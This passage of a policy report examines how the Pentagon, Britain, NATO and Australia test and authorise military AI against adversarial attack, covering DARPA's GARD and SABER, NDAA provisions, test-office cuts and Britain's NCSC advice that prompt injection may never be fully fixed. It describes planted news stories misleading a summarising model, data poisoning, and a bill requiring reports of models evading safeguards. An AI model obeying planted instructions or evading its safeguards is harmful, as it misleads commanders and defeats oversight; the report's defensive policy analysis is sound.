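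The programme's most lasting products were tools for testing. One was Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and run it again. DARPA (2021) presented this repeatability as its main purpose, since many published defences had been tested in ways that couldn't be compared. A companion toolbox contains ready-made attacks and defences. APRICOT is a collection of images for studying printed patches that confuse object detectors, like those RAND later tried on a Jeep. Google contributed a set of deliberately simple defences on which researchers could practise finding flaws.

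Practising on flawed defences teaches researchers to ask how an attacker would respond to a new defence, which a table of controls doesn't teach. But Armory mostly supplies known attacks, so someone still has to devise new ones.

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and passed some of its tools to the digital and AI office. Matt Turek of DARPA told DefenseScoop (2024) that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and against added noise. The defences may well be the best available, but they could still be poor. DARPA's public summary omits how often they held and whether any worked against an attacker who knew about them. The summary also concerns classifiers, so its results wouldn't carry over directly to a model that processes news.

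### SABER and the missing battlefield evidence

DARPA's next programme, *SABER*, starts from RAND's question of whether laboratory attacks work in a war. Its official page acknowledges that the department has little ability to assess its deployed AI for vulnerability to these attacks, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

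An authorizing official who approves a battlefield system accepts a risk that the Pentagon's research agency says it can't measure.

SABER is meant to build and equip a model red team to attack such systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase. SABER's manager, Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, explained the schedule in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of planning, the teams spend nine months on unmanned ground vehicles. They run four exercises, first measuring how the attackers and defenders perform, then testing repeatedly and using each result to improve the attack. They do the same with drones, then write up the methods for others to use.

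This design is much closer to a contest with an adapting enemy than anything in the 2025 guide. It should show how much a red team improves with practice, and perhaps how long the team takes to find a method that works outdoors. Bastian also wants the team to attack the whole system, including its sensors, data links and surroundings, because he thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the model. The RAND tests support him, as do the cases of ordinary hacking that Smith and Ingram describe.

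DARPA's public pages report no results so far. Proposals closed in May 2025, so a two-year programme would end in mid-2027 at the earliest.

SABER also leaves out most of the technology on GenAI.mil. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but wasn't looking at "classic machine learning" on the battlefield, so DARPA would do that. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, and companies do test their models extensively. But they test mainly for dangers their customers share, and few customers have to worry about a hostile army planting stories in the local news. Neither SABER nor the companies' tests address whether a military's own summarising tool can withstand an enemy in the field, at least judging by the programmes the Pentagon has made public.

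### New rules for authorisation

In September 2025, two months after the second version of the guide, the Pentagon announced a replacement for the framework the guide is built on. The Department of War (2025) said that the old Risk Management Framework relied too much on static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments, which slowed useful systems and left them open to sophisticated enemies. The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct has five phases, from design to operations, and the department promises automation, constant monitoring and live dashboards.

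This diagnosis is convincing and matches what Task Force Lima had found. A system that an official approved last spring may face different attacks this autumn. Continuous monitoring could reveal an enemy's workaround sooner, provided the dashboard measures the right thing. Monitoring tools are best at spotting intrusions, unpatched software and strange network traffic, none of which appears when a model reads a planted article. The announcement mentions threat-informed testing but not AI.

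The order of the phases is also odd. In the build phase, systems reach initial operating capability, when the first units can use them. The "comprehensive validation and stress testing" comes in the next phase, before full operating capability. If programmes follow that order literally, some users will have a tool before it undergoes its hardest tests. Task Force Lima's embedded testers would suit this arrangement because they could learn from the first users and limit the damage from any failure.

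It isn't clear how quickly the new construct is replacing the old framework. In March 2026, the operational test office's annual report still listed the Risk Management Framework as a source of data the office planned to use.

Officials also want AI to do some of the authorisation work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-2026 that an ATO can take up to two years and that generative AI could do much of the form-filling. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the department is piloting AI agents for this. Task Force Lima had suggested something similar.

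If the agents only copy settings from a server into a form, they save time with little risk. The risk grows when they judge whether the evidence is adequate. An authorizing official who receives a fluent, complete-looking file may be less likely to notice that nobody tested the model against planted documents, since automation bias could affect officials as easily as intelligence analysts. An agent that reads a supplier's paperwork is also reading an outsider's text, so someone could in principle use prompt injection against the approval process itself. Faster paperwork would be most valuable if the department gave testers the time it saved.

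*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a newer instruction that has more force than the guide and took effect on 8 September 2026. Each part of the department must assess the risks of each AI-enabled capability for its particular use and check before deployment that benchmark results and risk reduction are good enough. It must then keep monitoring the benchmarks while the tool is in operation.

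The requirement to consider the particular use is an improvement, because the same model can be harmless when it drafts award citations and dangerous when it summarises reports about a crossing. But the components decide what counts as good enough. If they choose benchmarks that contain only honest documents, the scores could stay steady throughout an enemy's deception campaign.

Most of the instruction's AI provisions concern code. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security, and projects must record which models, versions and important datasets they used. If engineers discovered that one version of a model was vulnerable, they could use this record to find software written with it. Intelligence staff could keep a similar record for summaries, listing the model version and source documents for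 each one.

### Cuts at the operational test office

In most of these checks, a programme's own organisation judges its product or chooses who does. The Pentagon's main independent check on weapons is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983. It oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary.

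On 27 May 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In the memorandum, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), he said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems. The office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians (The Washington Times, 2025), and was to keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

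Reported figures for the size of the cut differ because they measure different things. Kane and Chaudhry gave a figure of about half, which matches a fall from 94 people to 46. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones, fell from 126 to 30, or by about three quarters. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) says the staff shrank by 74 per cent and the budget by almost 80 per cent.

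Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year, far more than the salaries of a hundred or so officials, so most of the saving must have come from outside help and other spending. Because contractors had done much of the office's analysis, the headcount alone understates the change.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts limited both the depth and the breadth of the office's oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of the remaining staff now cover more programmes, or kinds of warfare in which they have no expertise. A small office whose experts are already stretched will find it hard to build expertise in a subject as specialised as AI security.

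The staff cuts may matter most for things the military buys quickly. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast purchasing route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law. GAO's covering letter notes that the office had several reasons for shortening its oversight list in 2025, so the staff cuts don't fully explain the reduction. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier projects. It also raised the need for more secure workspace for overseeing classified programmes, where the most consequential uses of language models are likely to be.

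DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more hopeful. In it, acting director Carroll Quade says the office has kept its objectivity and independence. He wants to combine stages of testing that used to be separate and to use data from contractors' tests, early users and security approvals, because faults are cheaper to fix when found early. The plan makes sense for a smaller staff, but it makes the office more dependent on evidence from others, including suppliers with a financial interest in the results.

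Quade also calls for sustained investment in test facilities that can imitate AI-enabled enemy systems. Testing whether American AI can be fooled is a separate need, though a good facility could do both. The report's chapter on department-wide programmes has ten entries, ranging from the F-35 to medical records, but none for the Maven Smart System or any chatbot. GenAI.mil opened after the fiscal year the report covers, so the next edition will better show whether the office examines it.

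Bastian named the test office as one of SABER's partners. If SABER produces a working AI red team in 2027, the office would be an obvious place for it, since the office doesn't answer to the programmes it assesses. Unless its staffing changes, the office would have 30 civilian posts for that work and for every other system it oversees.

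## What Congress has required and what has been made public

In December 2025, Congress passed several provisions on the security of military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December, seven months after Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office and in the same month that GenAI.mil opened.

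Because these provisions are law, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can't waive the security policy they require. It might still be able to waive the policy's detailed rules, because the department writes them itself.

### The policy required by section 1512

The broadest provision is the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). It gave the secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI. The policy has to address threats specific to AI, and the section names seven:

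- model serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model
- model tampering
- data leakage
- adversarial prompt injection
- model extraction
- model jailbreaks
- supply chain attacks

Prompt injection is a useful addition, since the department's July 2025 security guide never mentions it. The list omits evasion and data poisoning, but it is only a minimum. The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring systems so that they resist "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The planted story about the ferry would count as "manipulation" only if the word is read broadly.

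Section 1512 also orders a review of how effective the department's AI security practices are, with a report to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps, recommend improvements and list any extra money or legal powers the department needs. It must cover unauthorised software as well as approved tools, including models from foreign countries of concern. Covering unauthorised software is sensible because staff who find the official chatbot inconvenient may use another.

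But the section doesn't specify what evidence of effectiveness the department must produce, so officials could describe their procedures at length even if no red team had ever attacked one of the models.

### Contractors and section 1513

Section 1513 of the same act (U.S. Congress, 2025) concerns AI that the department acquires and the companies that develop, deploy, store or host it. The secretary must write a security framework and then put its requirements into procurement rules that bind contractors. The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It must also cover data poisoning, which the section treats as a supply-chain risk.

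The strictest requirements are for the most capable models. Contractors that hold these models would have to give them protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence and military command. This would make it harder for an enemy to steal a copy to practise on.

Better security at the supplier doesn't affect what the model reads once it is in use, so even a perfectly guarded model could repeat the story about the broken ferry. The section's definition of the technology it protects includes source code, model weights and the data used in development, but doesn't mention documents that a finished system retrieves.

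Congress was also cautious in the dispute over speed. When the secretary imposes requirements on contractors, he must weigh how much they would slow AI development against the security benefit. Hegseth's strategy makes a similar comparison, but section 1513 calls for the trade-offs to be open to analysis "in a transparent manner", at least within the department. The framework has no deadline; the secretary only had to send Congress a progress update within 180 days.

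### The assessment team and some smaller provisions

Section 1533 deals with whether models are good enough, a question the other two sections mostly leave aside. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the secretary must set up a team from across the department to assess and oversee AI models. The team is to develop a common framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The summary gives no dates for either step.

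A team like this could help close the gap between security and performance in the authorisation process, because writing a single framework would mean deciding whether a planted story is a matter of security or performance. The team would be even more useful if it could test models itself, because otherwise the programmes seeking approval would do the testing.

Some of the act's smaller provisions affect how well the department can resist an adapting enemy. Section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing without first giving Congress a certification. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services, which shows that Congress wanted faster approval as well as more security. Section 1532 bans AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

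Section 1541, which concerns recruiting contracts, aims to stop the department from rating news outlets for accuracy or buying such ratings. Ratings would be an obvious defence for a tool that summarises foreign news, since it could give less weight to sites that copy Russian state media. The Service describes the restriction as tied to military recruiting, so it probably wouldn't stop an intelligence unit from using ratings this way, but a cautious lawyer might still hesitate to approve a filter that scores news sites.

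### A document can exist without being public

The dates in sections 1512 and 1513 have passed, but the law requires very little to be made public. The table includes two reports that Congress would receive under a House subcommittee's draft of the 2027 bill.

| Document | Due | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|
| AI security policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | Nobody named |
| Report on AI security practices (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | House and Senate Armed Services Committees |
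| Security framework for contractors (section 1513) | No date | Nobody named |
| Progress update on the framework (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | Congressional defence committees |
| Count of AI incidents (2027 proposal) | Yearly, 2027 to 2031 | Congressional defence committees |
| Progress on rapid deployment (2027 proposal) | Yearly, fiscal 2027 to 2030 | Congressional defence committees |

Public websites don't show whether the secretary met the deadlines in the 2026 act, because he could have met all of them without publishing anything online. They also don't show whether the assessment team is at work, since it could be working without a published list of members.

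Other evidence would be more informative than a missing web page. Members of the two committees know whether they have received the August report and can say so without revealing its contents. Changes to procurement rules normally appear in the *Federal Register*, where companies can comment on them, so section 1513 should eventually result in a public record. A policy that applies to the whole workforce should also appear in training courses and contracts.

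The department does issue binding rules on AI, such as September's instruction on AI-assisted software, but that instruction would meet only part of section 1512. Even with a complete policy, outsiders would still need to know whether anyone had tested a model against its rules.

### The bill for 2027

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a subcommittee's draft from May 2026 with two proposals directly relevant to adaptation. They would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying new models quickly.

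Under the first, staff would have to report promptly when an AI system causes unintended harm, goes outside its approved limits or seriously degrades a mission. They would also have to report near misses. An official would sort reports by whether they need a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In the most serious category, the department would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued using the system.

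This could help units notice an enemy's workaround sooner. If an analyst at one headquarters catches the false ferry story, a central office could warn other units that use the same sources. At present, she might correct the paragraph without those units hearing about it. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that no federal programme monitors AI incidents comprehensively.

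The alert also finds weak points in the draft. The draft doesn't make clear who would have to report. It would bar the department from punishing people "on the basis of that report alone", which leaves room to punish them for something related. The firm, which advises contractors, thinks companies might become reluctant to share unfinished models with the government. That may be so, but the objection seems weaker for a model that half a million people already use.

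Congress would receive the number of reports each year, but it would be hard to interpret. Suppose an enemy plants 200 false stories in one year and staff catch and report 20. The next year staff are better trained, and they catch and report 40 of the 100 stories the enemy plants. Reports have doubled, but the number of stories that got through has fallen from 180 to 60. The department could estimate the share staff catch by planting harmless false stories itself, though an enemy's stories may be harder to spot.

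The draft also sorts incidents by the response they need and has no category for their cause, so an annual total could combine ordinary mistakes with sabotage. The required summary of trends would be a good place for the official in charge to separate them.

The rapid deployment framework would write the Pentagon's 30-day target into law as an objective for shared platforms such as GenAI.mil, and would let officials reuse evidence from earlier authorisations. It would also require the department to build an adversarial testing capability and keep a registry of each model's versions, performance and security status. The department could choose to include in the registry which old attacks still work on each new version.

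The framework requires the department to measure only how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a model. On its own, it would repeat the imbalance in Hegseth's strategy. The incident programme would give Congress a rough count of failures to consider alongside the speed figures, so the two proposals work better together.

A third proposal in the same draft, which may matter more for combat, would extend the department's policy on autonomous weapons to AI that materially influences decisions to use force, including tools for planning and target development. The new policy would require testing in proportion to the risk, records for tracing decisions, and quick reassessment when a model or its data changes. It might cover a language model that drafts intelligence summaries, depending on how the department interpreted "materially influence".

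### Where the bill stands

The House Armed Services Committee approved both the incident programme and the deployment framework on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed its bill on 22 July, mostly along party lines, and MeriTalk lists the incident programme among the bill's provisions.

The Senate committee approved a separate version on 12 June. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, the Senate bill would set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents. It would also require all the services to apply the Risk Management Framework in the same way, although the Pentagon announced in 2025 that it was replacing that framework. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as friendlier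 to industry and the Senate as more inclined to impose reporting requirements. The AI incident programme is a partial exception because it came from the House.

In July the Senate failed to get enough votes to start debating its bill. By 6 October the two chambers were working to reconcile their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In November Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies total defence spending as the hardest point of disagreement, followed by how to respond to possible further military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, expects Congress to settle the NDAA and defence spending at the same time. A budget dispute could therefore delay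 largely unrelated AI provisions.

The final text of the NDAA was still open on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were circulating proposals to add limits on chip exports. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so one will probably become law in some form. Negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber has passed. If they don't finish before the new Congress meets in January, the bill lapses and the new majorities can start again.

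### The Senate bill on commercial models

A separate proposal would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to tell it more. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, that would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Whether the bill would cover those companies could depend on whether the threshold refers to a contract's ceiling or to the money spent.

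The companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights. They would also have to report sabotage, suspected security incidents, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted on its own. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

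This would partly address Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that the Pentagon can't check what its vendors deliver. It would still depend on vendors reporting their own problems honestly, and the seven-day reporting period starts only when a company has discovered that a problem is material. A company that takes two months to reach that conclusion could report on time and still leave the military exposed for nine weeks.

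The reports would also go in only one direction, so a developer wouldn't learn from them about an attack on a classified network. The House incident programme comes closer to solving this problem because it includes a way to share logs and model information for analysis.

Banks emphasised theft and insider threats when he described the bill to Vincent, while Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Their bill faces the same January deadline as the NDAA unless negotiators attach it to the NDAA or the senators reintroduce it.

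### What auditors can see

GAO, the audit office that reviewed the test office cuts, can examine classified programmes and publish versions of its findings without the sensitive details. Its work on military AI has mostly been about management. In 2022 it told the Pentagon to improve how it compiled its internal inventory of AI projects. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and hadn't properly identified which of its staff worked on AI.

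These findings predate GenAI.mil, and the department has issued much AI policy since. They are still relevant to sections 1512 and 1533, because a department that struggles to list its AI will also struggle to secure it. GAO's newer review of the test office is more worrying, but it concerns weapons testing in general. None of these audits measured how well a language model resists an enemy's attempts to evade or manipulate it.

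Most federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The Pentagon is exempt, so outsiders can look up many of a civilian department's uses but have to piece together the military's from speeches, press releases and trade news. An inventory would at least show whether the Pentagon uses language models to summarise intelligence for commanders, the use that matters most here, though it wouldn't show whether a tool was safe.

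### Reasons for keeping results secret

The public can't see how GenAI.mil's models performed against red teams, how many times staff have caught manipulated output, or which known flaws authorizing officials have accepted. There are good reasons to withhold much of this. Publishing detailed test results and lists of accepted risks could save an enemy weeks of work by showing which attacks to try and which flaws remain unrepaired.

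Even a simple count of incidents can give an enemy feedback it usually lacks. If the Pentagon published monthly incident figures by command, and one headquarters' figure jumped just after the enemy planted its stories, the enemy would learn that somebody had noticed them and could switch to another method.

Confidentiality can also produce better information. People are more willing to admit a mistake if they won't be named in the news, which is partly why the House draft calls for protected reports that don't lead to punishment. Aviation has used this approach for decades. US pilots report near misses to a NASA programme, which removes identifying details before publishing the reports.

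These reasons don't apply to everything the department withholds. An enemy gains almost nothing from learning that a security policy exists, or that a team has been assessing models since June. Yearly totals across the department would reveal much less than monthly figures from one headquarters. The department could also publish how many models it had tested with a red team that adapts, how many days the testers had, and how many systems it had authorised with serious unfixed flaws. Its operational test office already does something similar for weapons, publishing an unclassified annual report on major programmes that omits the sensitive details.

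## How Britain, NATO and Australia assess the same risk

Britain sets out its main public rules for military AI in one directive, whereas American project teams have to consult guides, instructions and memoranda from several offices. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers everything from personnel software to weapons, and applies from early research until a system is scrapped. It separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. Even the "must" rules allow some leeway, because a cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" and tells organisations that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

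### What a British project must do about hostile interference

A project team must analyse the reasonable security threats to its system, put safeguards in place and tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains. The analysis must consider an adversary who poisons the data used to develop the AI or gives it a misleading input to make it produce a wrong answer. The team must also show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. The directive notes that an adversary may cause such inputs.

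It doesn't mention prompt injection or red-teaming. A team could test its summarising tool only on garbled pages, foreign slang and contradictory reports, none of them meant to deceive, and reasonably claim to have covered unusual inputs. A careful assessor would also ask the team to test the tool on planted stories.

The directive covers AI that supports military decisions but excludes common office software, such as Microsoft Copilot, if the material it produces carries little risk. If the analyst at the ferry crossing used Copilot to draft the morning summary, the directive ought to apply, but someone would first have to notice that an office tool was being used for intelligence work.

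The directive requires teams to establish and document where all the training data came from, partly to make sure that no adversary has planted a weakness in it. Few buyers of a commercial language model could do that, because developers seldom publish the details. Teams may depart from a requirement if they assess and manage the extra risk, and those using chatbots would probably rely on this exception routinely.

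Retrieved documents get less attention. One clause requires version control over all data that influences an AI's output. Read literally, that would include the local news site, but the clause appears in a passage about training. The ministry can't control what a foreign website publishes, but it could keep a dated copy of every page the model read, which would help investigators.

Two of the directive's requirements suit a contest with an enemy who adapts. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new, which should expose some hasty fixes. Risk management must also be able to keep pace with changes in AI. But the directive calls only for monitoring at an "appropriate rate" and doesn't specify how quickly a team should notice or repair a fault.

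It also recommends, but does not require, that the team identify alternative sources of information where AI advises an operator. For the analyst, those would be the drone pictures and the intercepts. This may be the document's most useful protection against a misleading summary.

### Who accepts the risk in Britain

Britain requires more senior approval for riskier uses of AI, whereas in the American process an authorizing official accepts the security risk. Teams rate each use of AI for ethical risk, which includes security because one of the ministry's ethical principles is that AI must be "reliable, robust and secure". The navy, army or other major organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to committees that oversee the whole department, and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers.

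Teams base the rating on the risk that remains when safeguards are "in place and working as intended", which is a weakness when an adversary is trying to stop them working. Suppose a team rates the summary tool as moderate because a filter removes planted stories. Once the enemy gets past the filter, the real risk may be critical, although nobody senior has accepted it. The directive requires teams to reassess risk throughout a system's life, but that helps only after they notice the change. A second rating that assumed the main safeguard had failed would show approvers how much the first depended on it.

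Each major organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance. When a system passes from developers to users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. If a system in operation goes outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. UK Defence Journal, citing the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), reports that all the major organisations have appointed their officers. These appointments are an early step and don't show how the officers judge a difficult case.

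The toolkit for assessing ethical risk is in the second part of JSP 936, which was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies discussion cards made with the ministry's research laboratory. Outsiders can therefore see that a team must rate its system, but not how it arrives at the rating. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a published handbook from the Defence AI Centre that gives developers and suppliers a better idea of the evidence the ministry expects.

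### Britain's cyber agency on prompt injection

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on computer security. It doesn't expect anyone to prevent prompt injection completely. David C, its technical director for platforms research, explained why in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers learned to prevent it by making the database treat such text only as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, so training it to favour its user's instructions, or marking which text came from outside, only makes an attack harder. He thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem properly, and that the best hope is to make attacks less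 likely or less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

His main advice is to limit what a misled model can do, using ordinary software rules that the model can't override. In one simple version, a model reading a stranger's text should have no more access than the stranger. An agent that reads foreign websites then couldn't change settings on a military network, whatever instructions a page contained.

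This works better for agents than for summaries. The tool at the ferry crossing may only be able to write a half-page summary, and the harm comes from what the commander does after reading it. In that case, the NCSC's position mainly supports having people check the original reports, or excluding untrusted web pages from the tool's sources.

David C also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal them. An enemy who has practised on a public version of the model would leave fewer failures in the logs.

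The post is advice, so it doesn't bind the Ministry of Defence. It is consistent with the directive, which bars teams from adopting AI they can't assure well enough for the risk involved.

Britain also funds research on these attacks through the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million. The laboratory studies how adversaries could attack AI and how AI could improve cyber defence. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, universities and industry, as well as the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which both took part in the 250-document poisoning experiment. The government gave the laboratory no role in approving military systems at its launch, so a military project would benefit only if the findings reached the project's testers.

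### NATO's strategy and its command system

NATO (2024) released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024 to speed up its safe adoption of AI. The published summary has a section on "minimising adversarial interference", which covers international norms, the need for foresight, and disinformation, including AI-enabled propaganda that could sway elections or demoralise troops. The section doesn't describe an enemy misleading NATO's own AI. Elsewhere, NATO lists protecting its AI technologies among the strategy's aims but doesn't name the attacks it has in mind. The alliance has published only principles and general aims on this subject.

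NATO's plans for testing are a little firmer. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the 2021 strategy said national test centres "could" support NATO's work on AI, whereas the new one says NATO's testing "will" use centres linked to DIANA, its innovation programme. These centres need to be able to judge whether an AI application is safe and follows NATO's six principles of responsible use. The summary of the new strategy doesn't set a test that a system has to pass.

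NATO's Data and AI Review Board oversees the principles. The people who run AI projects periodically assess their own compliance, and they will have to meet a certification standard once it is issued. In November 2024, JSP 936 described that standard as still in development. The Pentagon helped NATO write a toolkit for responsible AI, but an American official told Breaking Defense that the NATO version wasn't public.

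The alliance has been more open about buying and fielding its main AI system. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) announced the purchase of a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American software company, in March 2025. The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network. It can use models from Mistral, a French company, and from Meta, so it is more than a recognition system. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that staff built and deployed more than 50 applications on it during 2025 and that the data stays on NATO's own servers.

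Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported in November that Maven had reached only "initial" operating capability that year. The official date is better evidence, though meeting a technical requirement doesn't mean every headquarters uses the system well. The same article says everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, now has access, and that the rest of the alliance's organisation should follow.

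NATO says it tested Maven extensively, including in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026. The general who commands the Joint Warfare Centre said the system automated the exercise's scripting and the responses of the opposing force, which plays the enemy. He didn't mention any attempt to deceive Maven, although testers may have tried this in private.

Such a test would be worth running because few people may be left to catch a mistake. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a story in The Times, reports that Maven tracks Russian troop movements and suggests courses of action, and that 20 operators can now do analysis that used to take about 2,000 specialists. If that is roughly right, each operator is responsible for about a hundred times as much material as before and can't check much of it by hand.

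Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's modernisation work, said in November 2026 that trust in data sharing, AI agents and decision tools was "the most important thing" (The News International, *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*, 2026). Like an American ATO, security accreditation gives more reason to trust Maven's network than to trust Maven's conclusions.

NATO's researchers have looked at the problem more directly. The alliance's Office of the Chief Scientist worked with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on the study presented in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026). The study considers how an adversary might steal a model, poison its training data, deceive its sensors or damage its data centres, and it recommends that NATO keep and rehearse backup ways of passing information. Its recommendations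 are proposals to the alliance, not NATO policy.

Kunertova concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability and that only the consequences are greater. David C would probably disagree about language models, because he thinks engineers who treat prompt injection like an older attack choose the wrong defences. His argument is stronger on this point because it rests on how the models process text. In either case, Kunertova's warning that staff may struggle to tell foreign interference from an ordinary system failure is a reason to expect slow detection.

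### Australia's principles and methods

Australia's public policy on assuring military AI is less detailed. The government's policy for the responsible use of AI, which took effect in September 2024, requires civilian agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about their use of AI. It exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, though they may adopt parts of it voluntarily.

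The most detailed public document from the Department of Defence's scientists is *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, released in 2021. It grew out of a workshop and groups the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It gives project teams a checklist and a risk matrix, and proposes a formal assurance plan for larger programmes. Commanders and contractors don't have to follow it, because it's a research report.

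Like Britain, Australia has endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The declaration calls for rigorous testing of the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI throughout its life, but it isn't legally binding and lets each state choose the tests. In these documents, Australia sets out principles and a voluntary method, but no approval process comparable to the one in Britain's JSP 936. Australia's Department of Defence may well have stricter internal rules.

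The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber agency within the defence portfolio, is more specific about attacks. Its 2024 guidance *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, written with foreign partners, warns organisations about data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. It is written for organisations in general, so it doesn't explain how the armed forces apply the advice. The essays on The Forge about breaking an enemy's AI are personal views and don't explain this either.

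### Shared guidance on data security

In May 2025, Britain and Australia also issued *AI Data Security* with New Zealand and three American agencies: the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI. *AI Data Security* covers the data that organisations use to train and operate AI. It addresses compromised data from suppliers, maliciously altered data, and drift, in which incoming data gradually stops resembling the data a model learned from.

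Its readers include defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, so all of its advice applies to defence. It recommends that organisations record where data came from, control access, encrypt sensitive material and repeat their risk assessments. It also recommends detecting changes with digital signatures and checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.

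At the ferry crossing, signatures would let the headquarters confirm who sent each of the allied unit's reports and that nobody had changed it on the way. Signatures wouldn't help with the planted news story, but records of origin might, if they showed that five articles about the broken ferry all came from one website.

### How the approaches compare

| | Who decides | Testing | Attacks on its own AI | What is public |
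|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | More senior people as the rated risk rises | Compulsory, including unusual inputs and updates | Poisoning and misleading inputs named | Directive, but not the risk toolkit as of mid-2025 |
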